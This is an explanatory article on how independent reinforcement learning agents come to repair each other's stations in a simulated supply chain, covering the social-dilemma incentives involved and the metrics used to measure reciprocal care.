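# How reciprocal care emerges between reinforcement learning agents

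## Why helping is hard to learn for agents that learn alone

Reciprocal care between reinforcement learning agents means that agents, each learning only from its own reward, come to repair, feed or otherwise help one another, and stop when the help is not returned. The clearest case is a DeepMind and MIT simulation described in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021). The researchers put four agents on a simulated supply chain whose stations kept breaking down, and gave them no reward for repairs. The agents still learned to repair each other's stations. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect selfish incentives to prevail. That expectation is reasonable, given how such agents learn and how the gains and losses from helping add up.

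### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. The agent acts according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation and is here usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions become more likely if they brought more reward than expected, and less likely if they brought less.

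An agent is trained to increase its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value if γ is 0.99, but less than a hundredth of a percent if γ is 0.9. Discounting matters a good deal for helping because helping lowers the helper's reward now, and any benefit in return comes later.

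An untrained agent has no information about which actions bring reward, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look inferior. In Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, the agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way toward the sum of the reward it just received and γ times its estimate for the best action in the next situation. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) explain in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this procedure provably arrives at the right values for a single agent in a finite world with fixed rules. The proof requires, among other things, that the agent try every action in every situation infinitely often.

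### Several learners at once

The simplest way to train several agents together is to train each one with a method designed for a single agent. Each agent is then an independent learner, which means it updates its own policy from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

The other agents in the environment are learning too. An agent may correctly learn that a corridor is usually free, then lose reward there because a second agent has learned the same thing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formally describes how an agent's expected return can change because another agent has updated its policy, even when the first agent's policy and the rules of the environment stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it violates the assumption on which the single-agent convergence proofs rest. Hernandez-Leal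 and colleagues note that independent learning still scales well and often achieves good results in practice, but without guarantees.

If the policies do settle, they may reach a Nash equilibrium, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines as a set of policies in which no agent can improve its expected return by changing only its own policy. This definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for any agent. A learner can also get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that does better than any slight variation of it but worse than some very different policy. The independent learners in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) tended to get stuck this way early in training. Their returns later got worse and never stabilized, even though all the players in those environments could have gained by coordinating.

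### The dilemma in numbers

The donation game strips helping down to two numbers. Each of two players decides whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c, and refusing costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent refuses** | 3 | 0 |

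Whichever column the partner picks, the agent gets one point more by refusing. Yet two agents that both refuse get 0 each, and two that both help get 2 each. This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. (Game theorists say "cooperate" for helping and "defect" for refusing.)

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, whose four payoffs have standard letters: R for mutual cooperation (here 2), T for exploiting a cooperator (3), P for mutual defection (0) and S for being exploited (−1). The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) attributes the failure to cooperate to greed and fear. In the table, greed corresponds to the increase from 2 to 3 that an agent gets by refusing to help a partner that helps, and fear to the increase from −1 to 0 that it gets by refusing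 to help a partner that also refuses.

An agent can learn to refuse without a model of the game. Suppose its partners never help, and it starts with an estimate of 0 for both helping and refusing. It tries helping once and receives −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for helping falls to −0.1. The estimate for refusing is still 0, so the agent then helps only when it explores, and each further trial lowers the estimate for helping.

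Agents that start out more generous still learn to stop helping. If two agents each help half the time, each earns an average of 1 point per game. Either one can raise its own average to 1.5 by not helping, so learning pushes both to help less. Once both have stopped, each earns 0, even though every update was an improvement given what the other agent was doing at the time.

In the one-shot donation game, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent's action is its best reply to the other's. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that two Q-learners can nevertheless stay in a state where they mostly cooperate, if their initial estimates are optimistic enough and they explore at a rate below 1 − √(c/b). With the numbers above, that threshold is about 0.42, so an agent that acts at random one time in ten is well below it. The paper attributes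 this cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates. Refusing would still bring an agent more reward, and the cooperative state disappears once the agents explore enough. Two trained agents helping each other is therefore only weak evidence that helping is the more rewarding choice for them. One also has to ask how much reward an agent would get if it stopped.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

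Biologists had met the same puzzle in animals. Natural selection favors genes that benefit their carrier, so it seems that selection should remove help that disadvantages the helper. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton proposed that the helper may be helping relatives, who share its genes. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, gave an explanation that doesn't require shared genes, in which selection can act against cheaters, individuals that take help and do not return it. He applied his model to cleaning symbioses, the warning calls of birds, and human beings.

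Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues in which pairs of flycatchers could join an attack on an owl near neighbors that had helped them before, or on an owl near neighbors that had failed to help. Of 32 pairs, 30 went to the former helpers and two stayed at the nest. Help that depends on the same partner's help in return is called direct reciprocity.

Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, studied reciprocity as a prisoner's dilemma played repeatedly by the same two players. The best-known strategy for this game, tit-for-tat, emerged from a tournament. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds at the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each. A player that always refuses earns 3 points from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing in the other nine, and two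 players that always refuse earn nothing. Repetition can therefore reward helping through what the partner does next, but whether that reward is large enough depends on how heavily future rounds count.

This does not show that a learning agent would learn to reciprocate. Geng and colleagues stress that most research on reciprocity concerns natural selection or imitation, where successful strategies spread through a population. A strategy can succeed through reproduction even if no individual could discover it from its own experience.

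Independent learners struggle to discover reciprocal helping because no agent plays tit-for-tat at the start of training. Helping an agent that never reciprocates only lowers the helper's reward, and a habit of reciprocating brings no reward among agents that never help. If its partner already played tit-for-tat, a learner with a high enough discount factor and some memory of the last round could learn by trial and error that the partner returns help, even while treating the partner as part of the environment.

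Two agents that explore at random rarely help each other at the same time. If each tries helping on one occasion in twenty, both do so on the same occasion about once in four hundred. Even then, each would have earned more in that round by refusing, and helping could earn more overall only if the partner's later behavior depended on it. In a simulated world with space and time, helping also takes a series of actions. The agent has to walk somewhere, stand there for as long as the help takes, and give up whatever it could have earned meanwhile. Bakker and colleagues call discovering the benefits of care a "hard joint exploration problem" and describe staying at one's own station as a local optimum.

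Agents that learn independently mostly end up defecting in the repeated game. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reviews earlier work in which pairs of learners, each following the gradient of its own payoff, converge to mutual defection. Its own simulations of isolated pairs end the same way, even when the learning is noisy. A whole population of such learners also ends in unconditional defection if they all learn at the same rate. When their learning rates vary, however, the population settles on generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, and earns close to the best possible total payoff. This happens without changing the rewards or giving the agents a model of their partners.

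The result with varied learning rates is some evidence against the claim in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that independent learning often ends in mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives. Selfish updates make defection likely in these games, but the conditions in which the agents learn can change the outcome.

### What "care" means here

In the supply chain study, care means repairing another agent's broken processing center, the station where that agent earns its reward. Bakker and colleagues take the word from the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy, and cite the political theorist Joan Tronto. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto gives a definition she devised with Berenice Fisher, in which caring includes everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world in order to live well in it. Her examples of care-giving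 include a repair person fixing a broken thing. She generally excludes production, which happens to match the simulation's division between repairing stations and processing goods.

The match between the agents' repairs and Tronto's account of care does not extend to motive. Tronto sees care as both a practice and a disposition, defined by the carer starting from the other's needs. Someone checking vital signs in a nursing home may think of it only as a job, and she calls that "caring work", keeping the word "care" for cases where both the activity and the disposition are present. By her stricter usage, the agents' repairs would be caring work at most. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, Michael Slote equates care with a motivational attitude of empathy, while Diemut Bubeck requires no emotional attachment, only a need that the person cannot meet alone. The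 repairs come closer to Bubeck's account, since mending a station takes two agents.

A count of repairs therefore shows who repaired a station and who benefited, but not whether one agent felt concern for another or made the repair because the other needed it. Similarly, "self-interested" describes the reward that the designers chose, not a selfish character. An agent on the supply chain earns reward only by processing goods at its own station, and it loses time there with every step it spends on a neighbor's. Since helping earns no direct reward, the question is where an incentive to help could come from.

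## The Supply Chain world: its rules, agents and incentives

In the supply chain study, the order of the stations creates the first incentive to help. The rules of the simulated world let goods reach an agent only after every agent nearer to the source has processed them, so an agent loses income when a station upstream of it breaks. It loses nothing when a station downstream breaks, which makes help in that direction much harder to explain.

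### One episode, step by step

Bakker and colleagues' environment, Supply Chain, is a flat gridworld in which agents move one square tile at a time. Goods, called units, enter at a source tile, follow a fixed path past four processing centers and leave at a sink tile. Each center has one owner, and only the owner can process units there. The standard layout bends the path into a circle, but units still travel from a first center to a last one without looping.

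An episode, one complete run of the world before it resets, lasts 1,000 steps. On each step, a new unit has a 10 percent chance of entering, and the units already on the path move forward one space. A unit stops when it comes alongside a center. If the center's owner is standing on the processing tile, the owner processes the unit and receives a reward of +1, and the unit moves on. If the owner is away, the unit stays where it is.

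Units cannot queue on the path. When a unit is about to move into an occupied space, the environment permanently removes the moving unit, and no agent further along can earn anything from it. An owner that leaves its center will therefore find at most one unit waiting when it returns, however many arrived in the meantime.

Each time an owner processes a unit, its center breaks down with a probability of 25 percent, and a broken center lets no units through. Repair takes two agents, one standing on the processing tile and the other on a repair tile that belongs to the same center. An owner cannot mend its center alone. (In one set of experiments broken centers could also mend themselves after a random time, but the researchers switched this off in the standard version.)

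Suppose center 2 breaks as agent 2 processes the third unit of an episode. Agent 1 still earns its usual +1 for the fourth unit, which moves on and stops at the broken center. Agent 1 also earns +1 for the fifth unit, which then runs into the fourth and disappears. Agents 2, 3 and 4 now earn nothing, while agent 1 earns as much as before. Because units are discarded instead of queuing, the blockage never reaches back to center 1, so agent 1 has no reason of its own to clear it.

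The +1 for processing is the only reward in the game, and no agent receives a share of what the others earn or of the units that reach the sink. Agents also cannot punish one another or send messages. They can only move up, down, left or right, or wait for a step, so they help by walking to another agent's center and standing in the right place.

### The agents and their training

The researchers trained eight agents, each with its own neural network and its own reward, using an advantage actor-critic algorithm. Each network outputs a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of the return the agent can expect from its present situation (the "critic"). Training compares the result of each action with the critic's estimate. If an agent wanders onto a neighbor's repair tile and afterwards collects more units than the critic estimated, it becomes slightly more likely to go there again, even if the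 algorithm includes no concept of helping.

Bakker and colleagues loosely label the algorithm A3C, after a well-known method from 2016. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022), which describes DeepMind's open-source suite of multi-agent environments, explains that several papers from this line of research used the name for a learner that had come to differ from the original. The paper renames this learner "Actor-Critic Baseline" to end the confusion. Its core is a later algorithm designed to collect experience from many copies of the world at once. In the supply chain study, each learner drew on 400 parallel copies. Agents in these copies may act on slightly outdated policies, so the updates weight each experience by how likely the current policy would be to take the same action.

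At every step, an agent receives an image of 13 by 13 pixels, with a distinct color for each type of object. The image passes through one small convolutional layer, which picks out visual features, and then two layers of 64 units each. Their output goes to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one step to the next. Reciprocity would be difficult without some form of memory, because a single image can't show which agent made a repair fifty steps ago.

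The memory has practical limits, though. The researchers trained the network on stretches of 100 steps, a tenth of an episode, so training does not directly teach it to store information for use several hundred steps later. The discount factor of 0.99 also gives little weight to rewards that far ahead. Training includes two more elements, both unrelated to the goods. A small bonus for keeping the policy varied encourages exploration, and a side task of telling nearby moments apart helps the network form useful memories.

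Each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes. For every episode, the researchers drew four of the eight agents and assigned them to the four centers at random. Each agent was therefore at each center in about an eighth of all episodes and had to learn one policy that worked at all four. "Agent 2" in the study's results refers to whichever agent is at the second center from the source. When Bakker and colleagues write that agent 1 learned to return agent 2's help, they mean that the agents learned to return help from the second center when placed at the first.

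Random placement also restricts the form reciprocity can take. Any two of the eight agents meet in only about one episode in five, and usually not in the same positions as before. The image contains no record of earlier episodes, so an agent cannot build up a reputation or repay a favor from a previous episode. Any return for its help has to come within the same 1,000-step episode. Random placement also appears to affect whether care develops, since agents that always held the same center did not learn it.

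### What each agent would earn without repairs

The published rules are simple enough that one can calculate what the agents would earn if none of them ever repaired anything. The figures that follow come from this calculation, not from the researchers' reported results.

Center 1 survives each unit with probability 0.75. Agent 1 always processes the first unit, processes a second with probability 0.75, a third with probability 0.75², and so on, so it processes 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 units on average. Agent 2 processes a unit only if centers 1 and 2 have both survived all the earlier ones. Both survive one unit with probability 0.75², so agent 2 processes 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.3 units, on average. For the agent at center k, the expected number is 1/(1 − 0.75ᵏ).

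| Center | Expected units without repairs | Agents other than the owner that need this center for their own supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | none |

The calculation ignores the few units that would collide, and it assumes that a unit still passes when processing it breaks the center. The paper gives some support for that assumption because it equates the number of units delivered to the sink with agent 4's reward, which would not be quite right if the last center held back the unit that broke it. If centers did hold back the units that broke them, the expected numbers would be 4, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6, and the agents downstream would be even worse off.

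On either assumption the agents earn very little. A new unit enters every ten steps on average, so center 1 would typically break about 40 steps into the episode. Once the units already on the path had gone through, no agent would earn anything for the remaining 900 steps or more. Together, the four agents would process fewer than ten units. Staying at one's own center therefore wastes most of the episode, even though it looks sensible from one step to the next.

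### Why it pays to repair upstream

Now suppose center 1 has broken while the other three centers still work. If agent 2 stays where it is, it receives no more units. If it goes to center 1 and helps repair it, the chain returns to its starting condition. Because a center's chance of breaking does not depend on how many units it has already processed, agent 2 can again expect 2.3 units before one of the two centers fails. At the stated entry rate, discounting from the moment of the repair lowers this to about 1.9 units, so agent 2 still clearly gains by helping.

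Agent 2 also risks very little by going to help. With center 1 broken, no new units can reach center 2, so agent 2 can lose only those that had already passed center 1. An agent on the supply chain gains from repairing upstream even if no other agent ever helps it in return, whereas helping in the donation game always left the helper worse off in that round.

Help of this kind is also easier to discover than reciprocal help. The repair needs a second agent on the processing tile of center 1, where agent 1 has already learned to stand because it earns its reward there. Agent 2 can therefore discover the benefit by exploring alone, without agent 1 having to try something new at the same moment.

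The same repair is worth 1.7 units to agent 3 and 1.5 to agent 4, as long as the centers between them and the source are working. One helper is enough, so each of the three would prefer that another agent make the trip. Bakker and colleagues describe the collective problem this way on their conference poster. Agent 2 seems to have the most to gain from the repair, since its income depends on the fewest centers. Free-riding is a fairly mild problem while center 1 is down, because agents then earn nothing by waiting at their own centers.

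### Why it pays to repair downstream only if the helper keeps helping

When center 2 breaks, by contrast, agent 1's own supply is unaffected, and repairing center 2 does not directly add to it. If center 1 is still working, agent 1 also loses some income by making the trip. At the stated entry rate, it loses about 0.35 units on average if it is away for ten steps, and about 1.1 if it is away for twenty. The loss is smaller than the number of arrivals because one unit can wait. This is the donation game again, in which one agent gives something up and the other benefits.

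Agent 1 can gain from repairing center 2 only through what agent 2 does afterwards. Agent 2 has a reason to repair center 1 only while center 2 works, because new units from center 1 would stop at a broken center 2 and earn agent 2 nothing. So if agent 1 leaves center 2 broken, agent 2 has no incentive to help it.

One can also estimate this roughly for a chain with only these two agents. Suppose agent 2 repairs center 1 whenever its own center works, always processing the unit at hand first, and agent 1 never helps in return. Center 2 processes four units on average before it breaks, and agent 2 keeps center 1 running until then. Agent 1 then gets no more help. There is a one-in-four chance that center 1 broke on the same unit as center 2. Otherwise, it processes four more units on average, so the average gain over both cases is three units. Agent 1 therefore ends the episode with about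 7 units, compared with 4 without any help. If agent 1 also repairs center 2, the pair can keep both centers running until the episode ends. Their income is then limited by the number of arriving units, about 100 at the stated rate, and by the time they spend on repairs.

Agent 1 can help repair center 2 without giving up income. If it waits until center 1 has also broken, it loses no units by leaving. Once the two agents have repaired center 2, agent 2 has an incentive to help repair center 1, because its own supply depends on it. Neither agent has to trust the other to cooperate, unlike a player in the first round of the repeated donation game. The connection between helping and benefiting is hard to learn, however, because agent 1 has to repair a center that is of no direct use to it, and it benefits only after agent 2 has come over, the two have repaired center 1, and new units have entered.

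Bakker and colleagues use the same logic to explain the behavior in their simulation. Agent 2 learns that repairing center 1 brings it more reward only when its own center works, and agent 1 learns to repair center 2 to preserve that incentive. Agent 4 depends most on such exchanges, because no agent gets its units through center 4. Another agent has a selfish reason to repair center 4 only if doing so keeps agent 4 helping elsewhere.

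How many units an agent loses by leaving a working center depends on how often units arrive, and the published numbers for this are inconsistent. An entry rate of 10 percent gives about 100 units per 1,000-step episode. Yet in experiments with three branching chains, Bakker and colleagues report that the first agent processed between 119 and 136 units per episode on average. They also report efficiency, the share of entering units that reach a sink. Dividing the number of units that left by this share gives about 200 entering units for each of the three chains. Perhaps the rate was 20 percent, or those episodes were longer. At 20 percent, an agent that leaves a working center for ten steps loses about 1.1 units instead of 0.35. The expected numbers of units before a breakdown would not change, since they depend on how many units an agent processes, not on how fast units arrive.

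### Release, reuse and replication

The study appeared in 2021 as a full paper, a three-page abstract at AAMAS (a conference on autonomous agents) and a poster. None of them links to the code or a usable copy of the environment. No other group appears to have replicated the study, so the evidence for reciprocal care in the Supply Chain world still comes only from the original team's simulations, with eight runs for most experiments.

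*Melting Pot 2.0* offers more than 50 environments, but Supply Chain is not one of them. Agapiou and colleagues cite the 2021 study only as earlier work that used their baseline learner. Their newer version of the learner has the same discount factor, learning rate, exploration bonus and training length as the 2021 version, but also rescales rewards automatically. A group repeating the study would have good documentation for the agents, but would have to rebuild the world from its description and decide how often units should enter.

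The *Melting Pot* results also suggest that the supply chain agents help each other mainly because of how their world is structured, rather than because of a general tendency of the algorithm. In Clean Up, where some agents have to clean a river so that apples can grow for all of them, only agents trained on a shared reward did significantly better than random behavior. In Coins, another environment, none of the learners that Agapiou and colleagues tested came to cooperate. So a learner closely related to the one used in the supply chain, trained on its own reward for the same number of steps, often fails to cooperate. The comparison is imperfect because *Melting Pot* scores agents partly on how they do with unfamiliar partners, whereas the supply chain agents worked with others from their own population.

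Like Supply Chain, Coop Mining, another environment in the suite, includes some work that takes two agents. Two agents that mine gold ore within three steps of each other each receive a reward of 8, while an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Both partners receive their reward at once, so the environment tests whether agents can coordinate, but not whether an agent will help now and get something back later.

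*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), a more recent study of cooperation in networks, does not build on Supply Chain either. It uses its own game and does not mention Supply Chain in its review of related work. Individuals in that game decide whether to contribute to resource pools they share with their neighbors, and they change strategy according to a fixed rule based on local payoffs. Reinforcement learning trains only an outside planner, which decides how to divide each pool. Cooperation fell to almost zero when every member got an equal share and rose to nearly 100 percent under the trained planner. In Supply Chain, by contrast, the individual agents have to discover the value of helping for themselves.

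## How care and its reciprocity are measured

Bakker and colleagues counted repairs to find out whether their agents had learned to help one another. They put the counts into a table, the care matrix, and calculated two scores from it. The reciprocity score measures how evenly care runs both ways, and the other measures whether care goes upstream or downstream. Two agents that always help each other, whatever the other does, can get the highest possible reciprocity score, so a high score does not show that agents help in response to being helped.

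### The care matrix

The care matrix C has one row and one column for each agent. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the number of times agent i repaired agent j's center, divided by the number of breakdowns at all centers together. Suppose two agents play three episodes, in which their centers break down ten times in total. Agent 2 repairs center 1 three times, agent 1 repairs center 2 once, and both centers are out of order at the end of every episode, which accounts for the other six breakdowns. The matrix is then:

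| | Center 1 | Center 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Repairs by agent 1** | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Repairs by agent 2** | 0.3 | 0 |

The diagonal contains zeros because an agent's part in mending its own center does not count as care.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a row of C represents the agent giving care or the agent receiving it. In the prose definition, C tracks the care that each agent has received from each other agent, which suggests that the row is the receiver. Bakker and colleagues also place upstream care in the upper-right triangle of their matrices, which, with agents numbered from the top left, is correct only if the row is the receiver. But in the notation, the first index belongs to the agent that makes the repair. The formula for care direction also works as described only if the row is the giver, and the graphs of each agent's row total are captioned ["care given"](#). On their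 conference poster, they avoid the problem by referring to care "between" two agents. In the examples here, the row is always the giver. Swapping rows and columns leaves the reciprocity score unchanged but reverses the sign of the direction score.

Dividing by the number of breakdowns also hides how much care the agents give. A broken center cannot break again until two agents have repaired it, so without self-repair an episode with four centers ends with at most four unrepaired breakdowns. With 8 breakdowns, the agents must have repaired at least half, and with 80, at least 95 percent. In a chain with many breakdowns, the entries of C therefore add up to nearly 1, whether the agents made 80 repairs or 160. The undivided counts, which Bakker and colleagues plot separately, give the actual amount of care.

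### Care reciprocity

The reciprocity score S measures how symmetric the care matrix is. To calculate it, one splits C into two halves that add up to C:

C_sym = ½(C + Cᵀ) and C_anti = ½(C − Cᵀ)

Here Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. For each pair of agents, the symmetric half C_sym contains the average of what the two give each other. The antisymmetric half C_anti contains half the difference, with a plus sign for the agent that gives more and a minus sign for the other. The score compares the sizes of the two halves:

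S = (|C_sym| − |C_anti|) / (|C_sym| + |C_anti|)

The size of a matrix, written |C|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the two agents give 0.3 and 0.1, so the average is 0.2 and half the difference is 0.1. The sizes are √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 and √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, so S is 1/3.

With only two agents, S is the smaller amount given divided by the larger. If one agent gives a and the other gives a smaller amount b, the formula becomes ((a + b) − (a − b)) / ((a + b) + (a − b)), which simplifies to b/a.

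The formula can give any value from −1 to 1 for matrices in general, but the score for care cannot fall below 0 because the number of repairs is never negative. The difference between two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum, so each entry of C_anti is no larger in absolute value than the matching entry of C_sym, and the overall size of C_anti is no larger than that of C_sym. The two sizes are equal, giving S = 0, when care runs only one way within every pair.

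Bakker and colleagues do not specify which measure of matrix size they used, and their notation fits both the sum-of-squares norm and the spectral norm. The sum-of-squares norm is the simpler reading of their description. The two norms give the same result for two agents but not always for four. If every agent gave the same amount to every agent upstream of it and got nothing back, S would be 0 with the sum-of-squares norm and about 0.11 with the spectral norm. The choice has little effect on large differences in S, but anyone reproducing the exact values would need to know it.

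Because the formula squares the entries, one pair with a lot of care can dominate a whole group's score. Researchers who study animal behavior use closely related scores. *Testing reciprocity in social interactions*, by Leiva, Solanas and Salafranca, splits tables of social acts into the same two halves. One of its examples is a table of 239 grooming acts among six captive spider monkeys at Barcelona Zoo. The paper's index, the squared size of the antisymmetric half divided by the squared size of the whole table, is about 0.28 for this group, which corresponds to an S of about 0.24. Monkey 5 received 45 grooming acts from monkey 2 and returned only 3. Leaving out this pair, one of fifteen, would raise S to about 0.42.

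*Reciprocity of weighted networks* (Squartini, Picciolo and colleagues, 2012) proposes a measure without squares. To calculate this measure, r, they take the smaller of the two amounts in each pair, count it once in each direction, and divide the sum over all pairs by the total amount given. This gives the share of all giving that the partner matches. For the supply chain example, r is (0.1 + 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5, compared with an S of 1/3. For the monkeys, r is about 0.49, and leaving out the lopsided pair raises it only to 0.58. Compared with S, r has a more direct meaning and depends less on a single pair, though neither is the true amount of reciprocity.

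### Care direction

The direction score D is the care that goes upstream minus the care that goes downstream, divided by all care. In the two-agent example, agent 2 gives 0.3 upstream and agent 1 gives 0.1 downstream, so D = (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5. Written for any number of agents, the formula is:

D = Σᵢⱼ ([j is upstream of i] − [j is downstream of i]) Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if all care goes upstream and −1 if all care goes downstream. If a chain branches, two agents on different branches are neither upstream nor downstream of each other, so care between them counts only in the denominator and moves D toward 0.

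Direction matters because only upstream repairs benefit an agent that gets no help in return. Agents that only look after their own supply should therefore have a D near 1. If D falls during training while the amount of care holds steady or rises, agents have begun to help those downstream.

D can be 0 even when no agent returns another's help. For example, if agent 2 repairs only center 1 and agent 3 repairs only center 4 equally often, half of the care goes upstream and half downstream, so D is 0. But neither helper gets any help back from the agent it helps, so S is also 0. This cannot happen with just two agents, because S then always equals (1 − |D|)/(1 + |D|), where |D| is the absolute value of D.

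### What the reciprocity score misses

S compares agents only in pairs, so it can be 0 even when all agents share the work evenly. For example, if agent 1 repairs only center 2, agent 2 only center 3, agent 3 only center 4, and agent 4 only center 1, with each entry equal to 0.2, then every agent gives 0.2 and receives 0.2. S is still 0 because no agent helps the one that helps it. This is correct for direct reciprocity, which concerns the same two partners, but S would be misleading as a measure of fairness. Comparing each agent's row total (the care it gives) with its column total (the care it receives) would show the balance.

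S can also be high when no agent helps in return for being helped. If two agents repair each other's centers at every opportunity and the centers break equally often, S is 1, even if each agent would keep helping a partner that never helped it. The same is true of four agents that repair any broken center they come across.

Squartini and colleagues raise a general form of this objection, arguing that equal amounts in both directions can't by themselves show reciprocity, because they can arise by chance when each member of a network gives about as much in total as it receives. They therefore compare r with its expected value in random networks that keep chosen features of the real one, such as each member's total giving and receiving. In five networks of lending between banks, r was between 0.30 and 0.37. After adjustment for the value expected in random networks with the same totals, it was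 only 0.02 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is complete reciprocity. In three social networks, however, most of the reciprocity remained after the same adjustment.

A suitable baseline for the supply chain would be a group of agents that repair broken centers indiscriminately at the same overall rate. Bakker and colleagues compare S across stages of training and versions of the world, but not with this baseline. Differences in S between their experiments are still informative, but a high value alone does not rule out indiscriminate help.

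Unequal need can lower S even when agents help each other reliably. Suppose agent 1 processes 120 units and agent 2 processes 80, because some units disappear on the way. If each unit has a 25 percent chance of breaking the center that processes it, center 1 breaks about 30 times and center 2 about 20 times. If each agent repairs every breakdown of the other's center, agent 2 gives 0.6 and agent 1 gives 0.4, so S is 0.67.

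S does not depend on the amount of care. Two agents that each give 0.01 score 1, and so do two agents that each give 0.4. If neither agent gives any care, S is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. When repairs are rare, S also depends heavily on chance. If each agent repairs the other once, S is 1, but a single extra repair by either agent lowers it to 0.5.

Statistical tests can help distinguish a real imbalance from chance. Leiva and colleagues simulated 99,999 grooming tables in which either monkey in a pair was equally likely to groom the other. None was as one-sided as the real table, so chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance. A similar test could show whether an S below 1 reflects a real imbalance between supply chain agents. The test could not show whether the agents respond to each other's help, because it assumes that each act is independent of earlier ones.

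The care matrix does not record the order of repairs. If two agents repair each other's centers ten times each, C, S and D are the same whether the agents take turns or agent 1 makes all its repairs in the first half of the episode and agent 2 makes all its repairs in the second half. Only taking turns looks like an exchange of favors. Researchers would need the sequence of repairs to compare how often an agent helps after its partner has helped with how often it helps after its partner has failed to help.

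Averaging matrices across training runs can also make one-sided care look reciprocal. Suppose agent 2 helps agent 3 in one run and gets nothing back, and the reverse happens in another. S is 0 in each run, but if the amounts are equal, the average of the two matrices is symmetric and has an S of 1. This matters for one of the branching chains, where the runs ended in different arrangements. Bakker and colleagues print the matrices of all eight runs for that chain, so readers can check which pairs helped each other within a run.

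Averaging can also hide one-sided care within a single run, because the rows of C represent positions on the chain, and different agents take those positions in different episodes. If half of the population always helped and the other half never did, a matrix averaged over many episodes could still look balanced.

### Reward, efficiency and other measures of the group

Bakker and colleagues also report each agent's reward and the group reward (the sum over all agents), because the care measures don't show how well the agents do. A unit that passes all four centers on a straight chain adds 4 to the group reward, while one that disappears after center 1 adds 1. Group reward closely tracks total care, as one would expect.

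The other group measure is system efficiency, the share of entering units that reach a sink. The owner of a supply chain might care more about this than about the agents' rewards, and a world with a higher group reward can have a lower efficiency. A chain that branches after the second center had a group reward of 269 and an efficiency of 8.5 percent, while one that branches after the first center had a group reward of 234 and an efficiency of 26 percent. In the chain with the higher reward, the agents at centers 1 and 2 earned most of that reward by processing units that mostly never reached a sink.

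The need for several measures is common to games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number can adequately describe the state of such a system. They studied independent learners that collect apples from a shared area, where apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues use four measures:

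- **Efficiency** is the total reward of all agents per time step. It corresponds to group reward on the supply chain, not to what Bakker and colleagues call efficiency.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. One adds up the differences in reward over all ordered pairs of agents, divides by twice the number of agents times the total reward, and subtracts the result from 1. Equal rewards give 1. With four agents, the lowest possible value is 0.25, when one agent gets everything.
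- **Sustainability** is the average time within an episode at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means that they earn early and little or nothing later.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents still in play at each step, as opposed to sitting out after a hit.

These measures moved in different directions during training. After about 900 episodes, the agents harvested so well that they stripped the area bare, and efficiency and sustainability collapsed. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Later they learned to hit each other more often. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at a time, which let the apples grow back. Total reward alone would not have revealed the growing conflict.

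Equality and sustainability would be easy to calculate for the supply chain too. Without any repairs, the agents' expected earnings fall from 4.0 units at center 1 to 1.5 at center 4, which gives an equality of nearly 0.8. In the two branching chains above, equality calculated from the published average rewards is only about 0.60 and 0.54, even though the agents there earn far more. Equality can therefore be high because every agent earns little. Sustainability would distinguish these cases, since agents that never make repairs collect all their rewards early in the episode, whereas agents that keep the chain running collect them throughout. Peace has no counterpart on the supply chain, where agents cannot attack each other.

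| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Care matrix (C) | Who repairs whose center, as a share of all breakdowns? |
| Number of repairs | How much care do the agents give? |
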